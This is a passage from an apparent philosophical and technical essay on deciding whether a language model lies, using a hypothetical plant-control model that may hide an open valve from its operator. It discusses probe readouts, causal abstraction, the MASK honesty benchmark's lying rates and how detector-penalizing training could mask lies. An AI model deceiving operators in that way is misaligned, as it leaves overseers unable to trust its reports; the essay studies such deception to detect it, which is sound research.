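To see how large the class could become, we need a definition of what it is for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a low-level system L implements a high-level algorithm H if there is a way to translate between them that respects interventions. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers,

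$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The two results must match.

This definition allows different descriptions of one system. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with four inputs. If we apply their example to the plant, one description has a variable for whether sensors 1 and 2 agree, another for whether sensors 3 and 4 agree, and an output that is on when the two variables have the same value. A second description keeps the variable for sensors 1 and 2, but its other variable already has the output's value, and the output copies it. Each description translates exactly into the other, because sensors 3 and 4 agree just when the second description's two variables have the same value.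 But only the first has a variable that means "sensors 3 and 4 agree".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when researchers may translate a network's activations with any invertible map, that is, any map that loses no information and can be run backwards. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

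- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them one by one. Texts are countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer discards information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation would make the network produce that output.
- The network is big enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
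- The network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialized transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second one if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values that some input could have produced, the kind researchers normally use.

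The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since the activations that can occur are countable and the real numbers aren't, the map can encode each activation so that every entry of the code identifies the whole activation. Each entry then contains all the information about the input, so the engineer can choose any entry to represent the variable "the valve is open" and use it to look up the variable's value.

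An intervention replaces that entry with one from a different run, which produces a mixture that never occurs naturally. The proof can map such a mixture to any unused activation, so it uses one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the map is built using the algorithm's answers, the agreement between the network and the algorithm shows nothing about how the network works.

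Consider two algorithms for the valve model that always give the same replies. The first works out whether the valve is open and, separately, whether to hide this, then combines the results. The second works out what to say about the valve in a single step. If the assumptions hold, there is a perfect map from the network to each algorithm, but only the first has a variable for whether the valve is open that is separate from the reply. If the class included every invertible map, decompositions would disagree in this way about almost any belief, and nearly every verdict would be indeterminate.

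### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They scored each map by how often the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction after they swapped part of the translated activation between two inputs.

In their first task, a small network received four short vectors and had to say whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that compute these equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network represented the equalities in earlier layers. With more complex, non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the network's weights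 were random.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that can't do the task.

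These experiments show that unrestricted maps are useless as evidence of belief, because we could also use one to find the variable "the valve is open" in a network with random weights.

Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument than the philosopher Hilary Putnam's older one. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. His construction relabels physical states after the fact. If a rock passes through a thousand slightly different states in a second, anyone can pair them in order with the states that some program would pass through, and by this standard the rock has run the program.

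*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sets out the common reply that an implementation must also support claims about what would have happened otherwise. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 5 for 2 + 3, but the pairing for the rock covers only what the rock actually did. This reply doesn't defeat Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because their maps also give the right results for swaps between inputs. But the theorem assumes that the network solves the task and keeps all the information about its input, so it doesn't apply to rocks.

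Some ambiguity remains even when every claim of this kind is correct. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a system that computes AND or OR depending on how whatever uses its output interprets it. The output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the system computes AND. If high means "false", it computes OR. In the same way, anyone can relabel an honest valve model as a consistent liar, whose every belief about the valve is false and whose every answer is the opposite of its belief. No intervention can distinguish these two descriptions, so a standard of acceptability has to exclude one of them on other grounds.

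### Steering between one decomposition and all of them

Allowing only one decomposition makes every verdict determinate. But if an engineer calls a dictionary the only acceptable one because it is the one she has, she brings back the privileged decomposition by stipulation, and another engineer could stipulate a different one. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error is less arbitrary, but the verdict could then depend on a tiny difference in error, which is a poor reason to accuse a model of lying.

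Limiting the complexity of the map shrinks the class, and most researchers already do this by requiring maps to be linear. But a linear limit could exclude the correct description of a belief, because there is evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

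An untrained network can provide a rough test of which maps to accept. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly before training began and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training advanced. Requiring a map to do much better on the trained network than on an untrained one would therefore exclude the eight-layer map and admit the smaller ones, without requiring linearity. But a map could pass this test and still be wrong. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too may partly learn the task themselves.

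*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, intervening on the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was higher with more flexible linear maps than with pure rotations.

Preserving behaviour under intervention is a second possible constraint, but the theorem shows that it isn't enough, because the maps in the proof pass every swap the theorem covers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions also doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid maps between one algorithm and one network.

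Generalization is a better filter. In one experiment with the name-order algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and it scored poorly on different names. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Some learned maps did generalize to unseen examples of the same kind, so the test should use examples of a new kind. For the valve model, an engineer could fit the map on recordings from one tank and test it on another.

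### Four standards for belief

These filters apply to any variable, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards specifically for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they think a language model's behaviour gives too little evidence of its beliefs. They argue that it produces only text, and that nobody can elicit its confidence by paying it for accurate forecasts, as one can with people. This argument is weaker for a model that also operates a plant.

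Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model does well. This standard resembles the principle of charity, under which an interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker believes mostly truths about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy also excludes the relabelling that turns an honest valve model into a consistent liar, since the relabelled model would be wrong about every valve.

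But accuracy alone can't identify belief, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" and "true and easy to verify" apply to the same claims.

Coherence requires the attributed beliefs to fit together. If the readout returns "true" for "the valve is open", it should return "false" for "the valve is not open", and a paraphrase should get the same result as the original. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should score alike. The readout should also be consistent for combinations such as "the valve is open and the pump is running". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the readout should return "true" for exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd". But Herrmann and Levinstein's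 earlier study of truth probes showed that many properties other than belief are also coherent.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a readout trained on cities also works for valves. If a model represents truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation isn't uniform, although the model might still track truth separately in each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity rules out the lookup map from Sutter and colleagues' proof, because that map doesn't carry over to new inputs.

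Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output. In their example, a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The experimenter finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The test is harder for belief than for grammar, because what a model does with a belief depends on its goals. A model with the goal of informing the operator and one with the goal of deceiving her both do better with an accurate belief about where the valve is, but they give her different answers.

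Together the standards exclude far more representations than any one of them does, but they may still leave more than one. Representations meet the standards to different degrees, so "acceptable" is vague and somebody must choose a cut-off. An engineer who accepts readouts with 90% accuracy will have a larger class of acceptable representations, and fewer determinate verdicts, than one who insists on 95%. She should therefore report how the verdict changes with the cut-off. If the valve answer is determinately dishonest at both cut-offs, the vagueness doesn't matter for that verdict.

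### Does testing for use choose a decomposition?

A readout tells the engineer which number to change, but not how to change it. Take the activation vector (1.2, 1.6) and the probe with weights (0.6, 0.8), which gives it a score of 2. To test whether the model uses this score, she wants to reduce it to 0. At least three edits do that:

| Edit | New vector | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Move along the probe's own direction | (0, 0) | 0 |
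| Change only the first neuron | (−2.13, 1.6) | 0 |
| Change only the second neuron | (1.2, −0.9) | 0 |

Suppose the component that controls the refill reads only the second neuron. Changing only the first neuron then doesn't affect the refill, and the engineer would conclude that the model doesn't use the score. The other two edits change what the component receives, so they may lead her to the opposite conclusion. As with Clark's test, she needs a decomposition to choose an edit that changes only the belief, though it can be much smaller than a full dictionary.

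The circuit with four sensors has the same problem. In one description, an experimenter can change whether sensors 3 and 4 agree by setting a single variable. To make the same change in the other description, she has to set a variable to a value that depends on another variable.

The engineer can avoid dividing the vector by swapping all of it. She records the activation from a shift that was identical except that the valve was closed, and inserts it into the run where the valve was open. Since only the valve differs between the shifts, she doesn't need to hold the other facts fixed inside the network. However, the swap may also carry over raw sensor readings from the closed-valve shift, so a changed refill shows that later layers use some information about the valve, but not that they use a belief.

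Alternatively, she can apply the agreement rule to the test itself by listing a family of reasonable edits and counting a readout as meeting the use standard only if the results agree across the family. For the vector above they don't, so whether it meets the standard would be undecided. The choice of intervention brings back some dependence on a decomposition, but she can measure how much by checking how often different edits give different results.

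### What models with the same outputs have in common

The class of acceptable decompositions depends on standards that people choose. Mathematicians can define some classes more cleanly and prove what all their members share. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, do this for language models that match one another in the probability they give each possible next word in every context.

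In their setting, a model turns a text x into a vector f(x) and each candidate token y into a vector g(y). The probability of y after x is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the dot products matter. Suppose f(x) is (1, 2) and g(y) is (3, 1), so the dot product is 5. A second model might double the first entry of every text vector and halve the first entry of every token vector. It then has (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), and the dot product is still 5. The two models have identical outputs, but in the first the second neuron is twice as active as the first, while in the second they are equally active. A statement about which neuron dominates is therefore true of one model and false of the other.

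A linear probe can give the same output after the change if its weights are adjusted. On the first model, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. On the second, a probe with weights (0.3, 0.8) gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Parallel vectors also stay parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in the first model, it is in the second.

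Earlier theorems showed that models with the same outputs are related by an invertible linear map if their vectors have the same number of dimensions and the text vectors and token vectors both use all of them. Marconato and colleagues drop these conditions and show that the linear relation still holds between the parts of the vectors that contribute to the dot products. Any other part can differ freely between models with the same outputs, because it doesn't affect the next word. If a model represented "the valve is open" only in that part of its final text vectors, another model could have the same outputs without representing it there.

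Their main result is that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all of the equivalent models or in none. In one example, the researcher adds the question "Is the text written in English?" to various texts. Suppose that, in one model, a flat boundary separates the vectors of texts for which "yes" is the most likely answer from the vectors of texts for which "no" is. Then every model with the same outputs also has such a boundary. The corresponding property for the plant would be a flat boundary between the vectors of logs after which the model would say that the valve is open and those after which it would say that it is closed.

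This supports judging honesty by readouts rather than by individual units. Joshi and colleagues make a related point by matching tasks to the kind of equivalence they require. Editing particular items of a model's knowledge requires the individual elements, whereas a yes-or-no classification needs a representation only up to a linear transformation and a shift. A verdict on honesty is a yes-or-no classification, so by this account it needs only the weaker equivalence.

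But the theorem doesn't show how to read a model's beliefs. The property in the example concerns what the model would answer, so if the model lies about the valve, the boundary separates its lies. More generally, the outputs determine any property shared by all models with those outputs, so no such property could distinguish two models with the same outputs if only one of them was lying. The theorem also concerns exact equality of outputs and the vectors at the final layer. It compares different models, whereas the argument about honesty concerns different decompositions of one model.

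### A procedure with twenty readouts

Nobody can list every acceptable decomposition, so an engineer has to work with a sample. She could train and screen many varied readouts, as in the direct test of premise 4, adding a complexity limit to the standards. She would then apply the readouts that pass to each answer, give a verdict where they all agree, and otherwise record the answer as undecided, along with how the readouts split.

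Suppose she trains 200 readouts and 20 pass. Each returns "believes open", "believes closed" or "neither". The numbers below are invented. In all four cases, the model has said, "The valve is closed."

| Answer | Believes open | Believes closed | Neither | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Dishonest |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Honest |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | Undecided |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 8 | Dishonest, but undecided whether it disbelieved its answer |

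Answer 4 is another case in which the readouts agree on the whole verdict but not on any belief. Under every readout, the model asserted something it didn't believe, which is dishonest by the definition in *Truthful AI*. But the model lied only if it believed its answer was false, and eight readouts don't show that it did.

The split for answer 3 isn't a 65% probability that the model believes the valve is open. If the engineer added ten near-copies of a readout that returns "believes closed", the share of readouts returning "believes open" would drop from 65% to 43% without any new evidence about the model.

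Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the sample grows. If each readout makes random, independent mistakes on 2% of answers, all twenty will be right about only 67% of answers (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and 200 readouts will all be right about under 2%. The engineer could avoid this by requiring 95% agreement, but then she may accept each of two claims but not the two together. If 19 of 20 readouts return "the valve is open" and a different 19 return "the pump is running", each claim reaches 95%, but only 18 readouts support both, which is 90%. Unanimity never has this problem when each readout is coherent. She could also remove some of the noise before counting by training several copies of each readout from different random starting points and averaging them.

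### When agreement proves little

Even if twenty readouts agree, one acceptable readout that gives a different result is enough to make a case undecided, so the engineer should look for one. For answer 1, she could train a readout that meets all the standards but returns "believes closed" on that answer. If she succeeds without losing accuracy elsewhere, answer 1 was never determinate. If reversing the verdict lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, the verdict is robust. This search is informative only with a limit on the readout's complexity, because a flexible readout could simply memorize one exception. Even a linear readout has thousands of weights to adjust, so she should report how much accuracy is lost with each reversal, not just whether the reversal is possible.

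Shared training data is a more serious reason to distrust unanimity. Deception probes varied far more with the choice of training prompts than with the choice of layer, and readouts built from the same examples may agree because they learned the same mistake. Varying the examples helps, but all labelled data come from questions that people can answer. Twenty readouts might all learn to detect "true and easy to verify" and then agree on the wrong answer about a valve that nobody can inspect. One remedy is to train some readouts on rival properties, such as "what a typical operator would believe". If such a readout fails the standards, that is evidence that the standards can distinguish belief from that property. If it passes, it belongs in the class, and its disagreements with the others are real splits.

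The rule may also fail to decide the cases that matter most. Readouts tend to agree on simple facts, such as the capital of France. They are more likely to split when the model is under pressure, playing a role or reasoning about something new, and detectors have done worst on lies that no prompt requested. If a developer trains a model in a way that penalizes the answers its readouts flag, some dishonest answers may become undecided without becoming honest. The share of undecided answers is therefore worth tracking, because a rise after training would be a warning sign even if the number of determinate lies fell.

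Calling a case undecided doesn't commit anyone to treating the model as honest. An investigator should accuse a model of lying, or publish that claim, only if every acceptable readout agrees. An alarm in the control room can go off if even one acceptable readout returns "believes open" when the model has said "closed", because a false alarm only means that someone walks to the valve. If developers could clear a model by finding one readout that disagrees, they would have a reason to keep adding readouts, so someone else should fix the set of acceptable readouts in advance.

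## Defining honesty by behaviour

The agreement rule still depends on someone choosing which decompositions are acceptable. A second repair drops decompositions and relies on interpretationism. On this view, the valve model believes the valve is open if attributing that belief to it best predicts its behaviour across many situations. If it has that belief and says "closed", it is dishonest, whatever engineers find in its activations.

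Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this account for language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They allow that an explicit internal representation of p might be enough for believing p, but deny that it is necessary. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how an interpretationist infers mental states from actions. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

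In 2023, Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception with a stricter behavioural test for belief. An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and if p makes a difference to what it does. One agent deceives another about p if it intentionally causes the other to believe p, p is false, and the first agent does not believe p. To apply the test at the plant, the engineer could compare tonight's conduct with two further runs, in which a trusted message tells the model where the valve is:

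| What the model receives | Refill | Answer to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's readings | Holds back | "Closed" |
| A message that the valve is open | Holds back | "Closed" |
| A message that the valve is closed | Goes ahead | "Closed" |

Tonight the model behaves as it does in the run with the "open" message and not as it does in the other run, so it believes that the valve is open. Its answer doesn't count against this, because it also says "closed" after being told that the valve is open. The divided model in case two would hold back the refill and report "open" after a clear message that the valve is open, so what it does tonight matches neither message. It therefore believes neither that the valve is open nor that it is closed, and its answer is dishonest without being a lie.

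The engineer needs only inputs and outputs for this test. Premises 2 to 4 are about the parts of a network, so they don't undermine it.

### Beliefs with no part of their own

One reason to define belief by behaviour is to avoid disputes about parts. Another is that a system may know things that none of its components represents. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent can learn this habit and plan around it, yet the program may have no component that stands for discovered attacks, because each one arises separately from the search. Smith and colleagues, following Dennett, call such a representation tacit. They don't think language models are likely to use this particular mechanism, but they offer the program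 as proof that a system can behave in regular ways without a shared internal cause.

Researchers have good evidence that networks encode many concepts as directions, but this doesn't show that networks encode all their knowledge that way. If the valve model's belief were tacit, no dictionary would contain it, however accurate. The belief would then be absent from every acceptable decomposition, and anyone applying the agreement rule would conclude, confidently but wrongly, that the model lacked it.

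A more extreme case is a lookup table that stores a response to every possible prompt. Its entry for the operator's question is "closed", but its entries for questions about the refill, the tank level and the maintenance schedule all presuppose an open valve. Judged from the outside, the first entry looks like a lie. But the entries are in no meaningful order, so a detector trained on the table's internals could not learn from some lies how to find others.

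In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that answers from a lookup table, as an objection to purely behavioural accounts of intelligence. A strict behaviourist must accept that the table believes the valve is open if its answers consistently fit that belief. Many people find this absurd, since nothing in the table connects one entry to the next. Smith and colleagues point out that a table covering every possible input to GPT-3 would need vastly more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will build one. But a network could memorize some answers and work out others, so it still matters whether a consistent set of answers has a common source.

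*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which he places between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down somewhere inside it, as in a database. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs match the rule. Tacit knowledge requires a causal structure inside the system that corresponds to the pattern in its behaviour.

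Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower passes through the same internal process on its way to "Paris". In another, the network has memorized each sentence separately. The two versions may give identical answers, but changing the shared process changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorized link changes only one. Budding cites preliminary evidence that language models can be like the first version. Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the edited model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower.

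Davies thought neural networks could not have tacit knowledge, because the pattern for a word like "coffee" varies with its context and so can't reliably trigger a single process. Budding replies that language models place similar inputs close together, and that this closeness is enough. She doesn't require the shared process to have a meaning of its own, and she leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to belief.

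An engineer could use the idea to strengthen the behavioural criterion by testing whether the model's refill decision, its forecast of the tank level and its answers to other staff all change together when she alters one internal state. This test rules out the lookup table without requiring the model to have a "valve open" unit. But it partly brings back the problem of choosing a decomposition, because she has to choose what to alter, and different edits can give different results.

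### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* defines belief by what a model says. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing is pressing it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The designers collected 1,500 examples, published 1,000 of them and kept 500 back to check whether developers were training to the test. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has five steps:

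1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking it for a press statement that would read better if the facts were different.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model reads every reply and records which answer it commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no commitment.
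4. A program compares the pressured answer with the neutral one. If they differ, the model lied. If the model was evasive under pressure, or its neutral answers were inconsistent, the program records that separately and does not count it as a lie.
5. The program also compares the neutral answer with the truth, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

The designers tested 30 models available in early 2025. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, 26.6%, and Grok 2 the highest, 63.0%. No model they plotted was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The correlations still support separating honesty from accuracy, because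 a test that mixed the two could have reported the larger models as more honest.

To check the second language model's verdicts, the designers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with it on 86.4%. That is adequate for ranking models whose rates differ by twenty points, but roughly one in seven individual verdicts was doubtful. The score is one minus the lying rate, so a model that evaded every pressured question would score perfectly.

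A deeper difficulty is that MASK relies on an assumption to decide which of the model's two answers is its belief, namely that pressure distorts answers and neutral questions do not. It also assumes that a false answer under pressure is an attempt to mislead. The scenarios are designed to create that intention, but MASK does not test for it in each reply.

### When a contradiction is not a lie

Smith and colleagues give reasons to doubt both assumptions. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. An incident has occurred that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but wrote this as a scene from a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and meeting the President's gaze. Under MASK's procedure, this is a lie because the reply contradicts a fact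 in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding anything. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

Smith and colleagues tested this by asking four Google models whether they were likely to encounter such prompts in real use. All but one, a version of Gemma, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real user prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have led the models to notice that the scenarios were artificial.

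A prompt can also change what a model believes. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then asked about its identity. If the researcher takes Gemini's belief from an ordinary conversation, "I am Qwen" is a lie. But Gemini held on to the Qwen identity unless Smith and colleagues produced convincing evidence against it or used something close to a jailbreak. When they told models to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt, by contrast, the models almost always dropped the character at once.

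Smith and colleagues think the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so that its answer was false but honest. They doubt that Gemini was only obeying instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, and neither did instructions to play more outlandish characters. MASK's designers exclude prompts that offer new evidence about the proposition, but a plain statement in the prompt seems to have been enough to change Gemini's belief.

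Suppose a model at the plant is asked whether tonight's readings show that the drain valve is open. It answers "open" when the question is neutral, and "closed" when the prompt also says that it is the assistant for Unit 4, where the drain valve stays shut at night. The second answer may be a lie to suit its role, or it may equally be the model's honest view of a different unit.

Sometimes a false answer involves no beliefs about the listener. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The whining gives its owner a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest similar tests for models, in which researchers vary what the listener appears to believe. The engineer could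 have the operator mention that she is standing next to the valve. This gives the model good reason to change its answer if it is trying to mislead her, but not if it has a fixed habit of saying "closed".

### The missing legs of the triad

Interpreters usually rely on what Smith and colleagues call the intentional triad of belief, desire and action. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. For example, we are fairly sure that dogs want food, so we can infer that a dog walking past a closed cupboard probably doesn't believe there is food in it.

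Interpreters often have to infer both a language model's beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour. There is no agreement on what goals language models have, if any. Training selects for low loss, but a model need not think about its loss, just as animals selected for reproductive fitness don't generally think about fitness. Beliefs are hard to hold fixed while investigating goals, because a change of context can alter them or start a role-play.

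Behavioural evidence of lying is weaker for a chatbot than for a person. The best evidence that a person is lying is an action that contradicts their words, such as selling their shares after praising the company. A chatbot's actions are themselves words, so if it says "open" in one conversation and "closed" in another, neither statement is better evidence of what it believes.

Researchers sometimes estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If it answers "closed" in 75 of 100 trials, they infer that it is about 75% confident. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, show how much this estimate depends on the settings the user chooses. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the user sets a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.75 for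 "closed" and 0.25 for "open" at a temperature of 1, they become 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.5, and about 0.63 and 0.37 at 2. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely words, and with a strict enough setting the same model would answer "closed" every time.

Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no discarding, because those settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. This avoids an arbitrary choice of settings. But they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it, and they advise caution.

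Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act through software tools, where a model's actions can differ from its statements. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes one such study. Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils by calling a tool. After the models had read or debated more about the topic, their stated opinions shifted, and their choices shifted accordingly. The valve model can also act, since it controls the refill, which is why its conduct looks so incriminating.

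### Different beliefs, the same conduct

It looks less incriminating once we ask which goals we are assuming. At least three interpretations predict that the model will hold back the refill and say "closed":

| Belief | Goal | Was the answer honest? |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | Avoid wasting chemicals, and hide the fault from the operator | No, it was a lie |
| The valve is closed | Never refill until somebody has checked the valve | Yes |
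| None either way | Never refill until somebody has checked the valve, and always give a definite answer | No, but it was not a lie |

Friedman and Duede point to the distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. To accept p, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An electrician may treat every wire as live without believing that every wire is. Acceptance can influence what a model does, appear in many subject areas and be fairly coherent, so Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can tell it from belief. Ward and co-authors' test also has trouble separating the two, because an agent that merely accepts p still acts as though p were true. In the table, the cautious model accepts that the valve may be open but believes that it is closed.

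Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the stakes. Beliefs respond to evidence and don't change with the stakes, while acceptance does. So the engineer can make the refill urgent or the chemical worthless. If the model then goes ahead with the refill, it probably held back earlier out of caution. If it still holds back, it becomes more likely that the model believes the valve is open, since refilling a draining tank would achieve nothing.

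Experiments of this kind eliminate many rivals, but some can survive all of them. Suppose that refilling with the valve open would waste 10 units of chemical, and that waiting with the valve closed would cause a delay as bad as losing 20 units. One model is 80% confident that the valve is open and gives equal weight to losses in either situation. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from refilling and 0.2 × 20 = 4 from waiting, so it waits. Another model is only 50% confident that the valve is open, but gives four times as much weight to losses when the valve is open. Its weighted expected loss is 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 20 from refilling and 0.5 × 20 = 10 from waiting, so it also waits.

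Each of the second model's totals is 2.5 times the first model's, whatever the two costs are, so changing the stakes can't tell the models apart. New evidence can't either, because a reading that doubles the odds of an open valve doubles them for both. Yet the first model disbelieves the answer "closed", while the second has no opinion on it.

As Keeling and Street summarize a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, if an agent's preferences among actions meet certain consistency conditions, one can represent it as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of degrees of confidence. The theorem does not rule out the two valve models, because Savage's framework assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world. Interpreters routinely make this assumption about people, and it is often reasonable. For a model with unfamiliar goals, whether it holds is part of what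 we would like to find out.

In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result, that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. An agent that always does the best thing for some goal behaves exactly like an agent that always does the worst thing for the opposite goal. They also showed that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to pick out the sensible combination. Interpreters reject perverse combinations because they assume agents are roughly rational, much as we used the principle of charity to reject the description of an honest valve model as a consistent liar.

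In 2025, Bellot and co-authors assumed that a model of the world guides an agent, and derived limits on what the agent's behaviour in some environments reveals about its behaviour in new ones. In general, the observations leave a range of possible behaviour, so two interpretations that fit the agent's whole record may imply different behaviour in a new environment, such as the next plant it runs.

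Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a man reaches his office and says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, but he is plainly honest when he says it is at home. Differences in how finely beliefs are described don't threaten verdicts on honesty here, just as they didn't when they arose between dictionaries.

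The rows in the table of interpretations, however, disagree about whether the model lied. To that extent, defining belief by behaviour makes the answer depend on the chosen interpretation instead of the chosen decomposition. This is still an improvement. Rival interpretations all concern valves, refills and operators, so researchers can usually think of a situation in which those interpretations imply different behaviour. Creating that situation often takes less work than training another dictionary. Where interpretations remain tied, the agreement rule applies to them as it did to decompositions.

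### What competence reveals

A 2025 theorem by Richens and co-authors gives some reason to expect fewer ties as agents become more capable. They showed that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. The better the agent performs and the more steps it can handle, the more accurate the extracted model must be.

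The method infers what an agent believes from its choice between two goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely the agent thinks a certain valve is to drain a tank within an hour of being opened. She lets the agent choose whether its goal is for the tank to drain at least r times in ten attempts or fewer than r times. An agent that puts the probability at 0.7 should choose "at least" when r is 7, because that has a 65% chance of success. When r is 8, the chance falls to 38%, so it should switch to "fewer". The experimenter can infer the agent's estimate from the value of r at which it switches, and using more attempts makes her measurement more precise. She doesn't need to look inside the agent or decide how to divide its activations.

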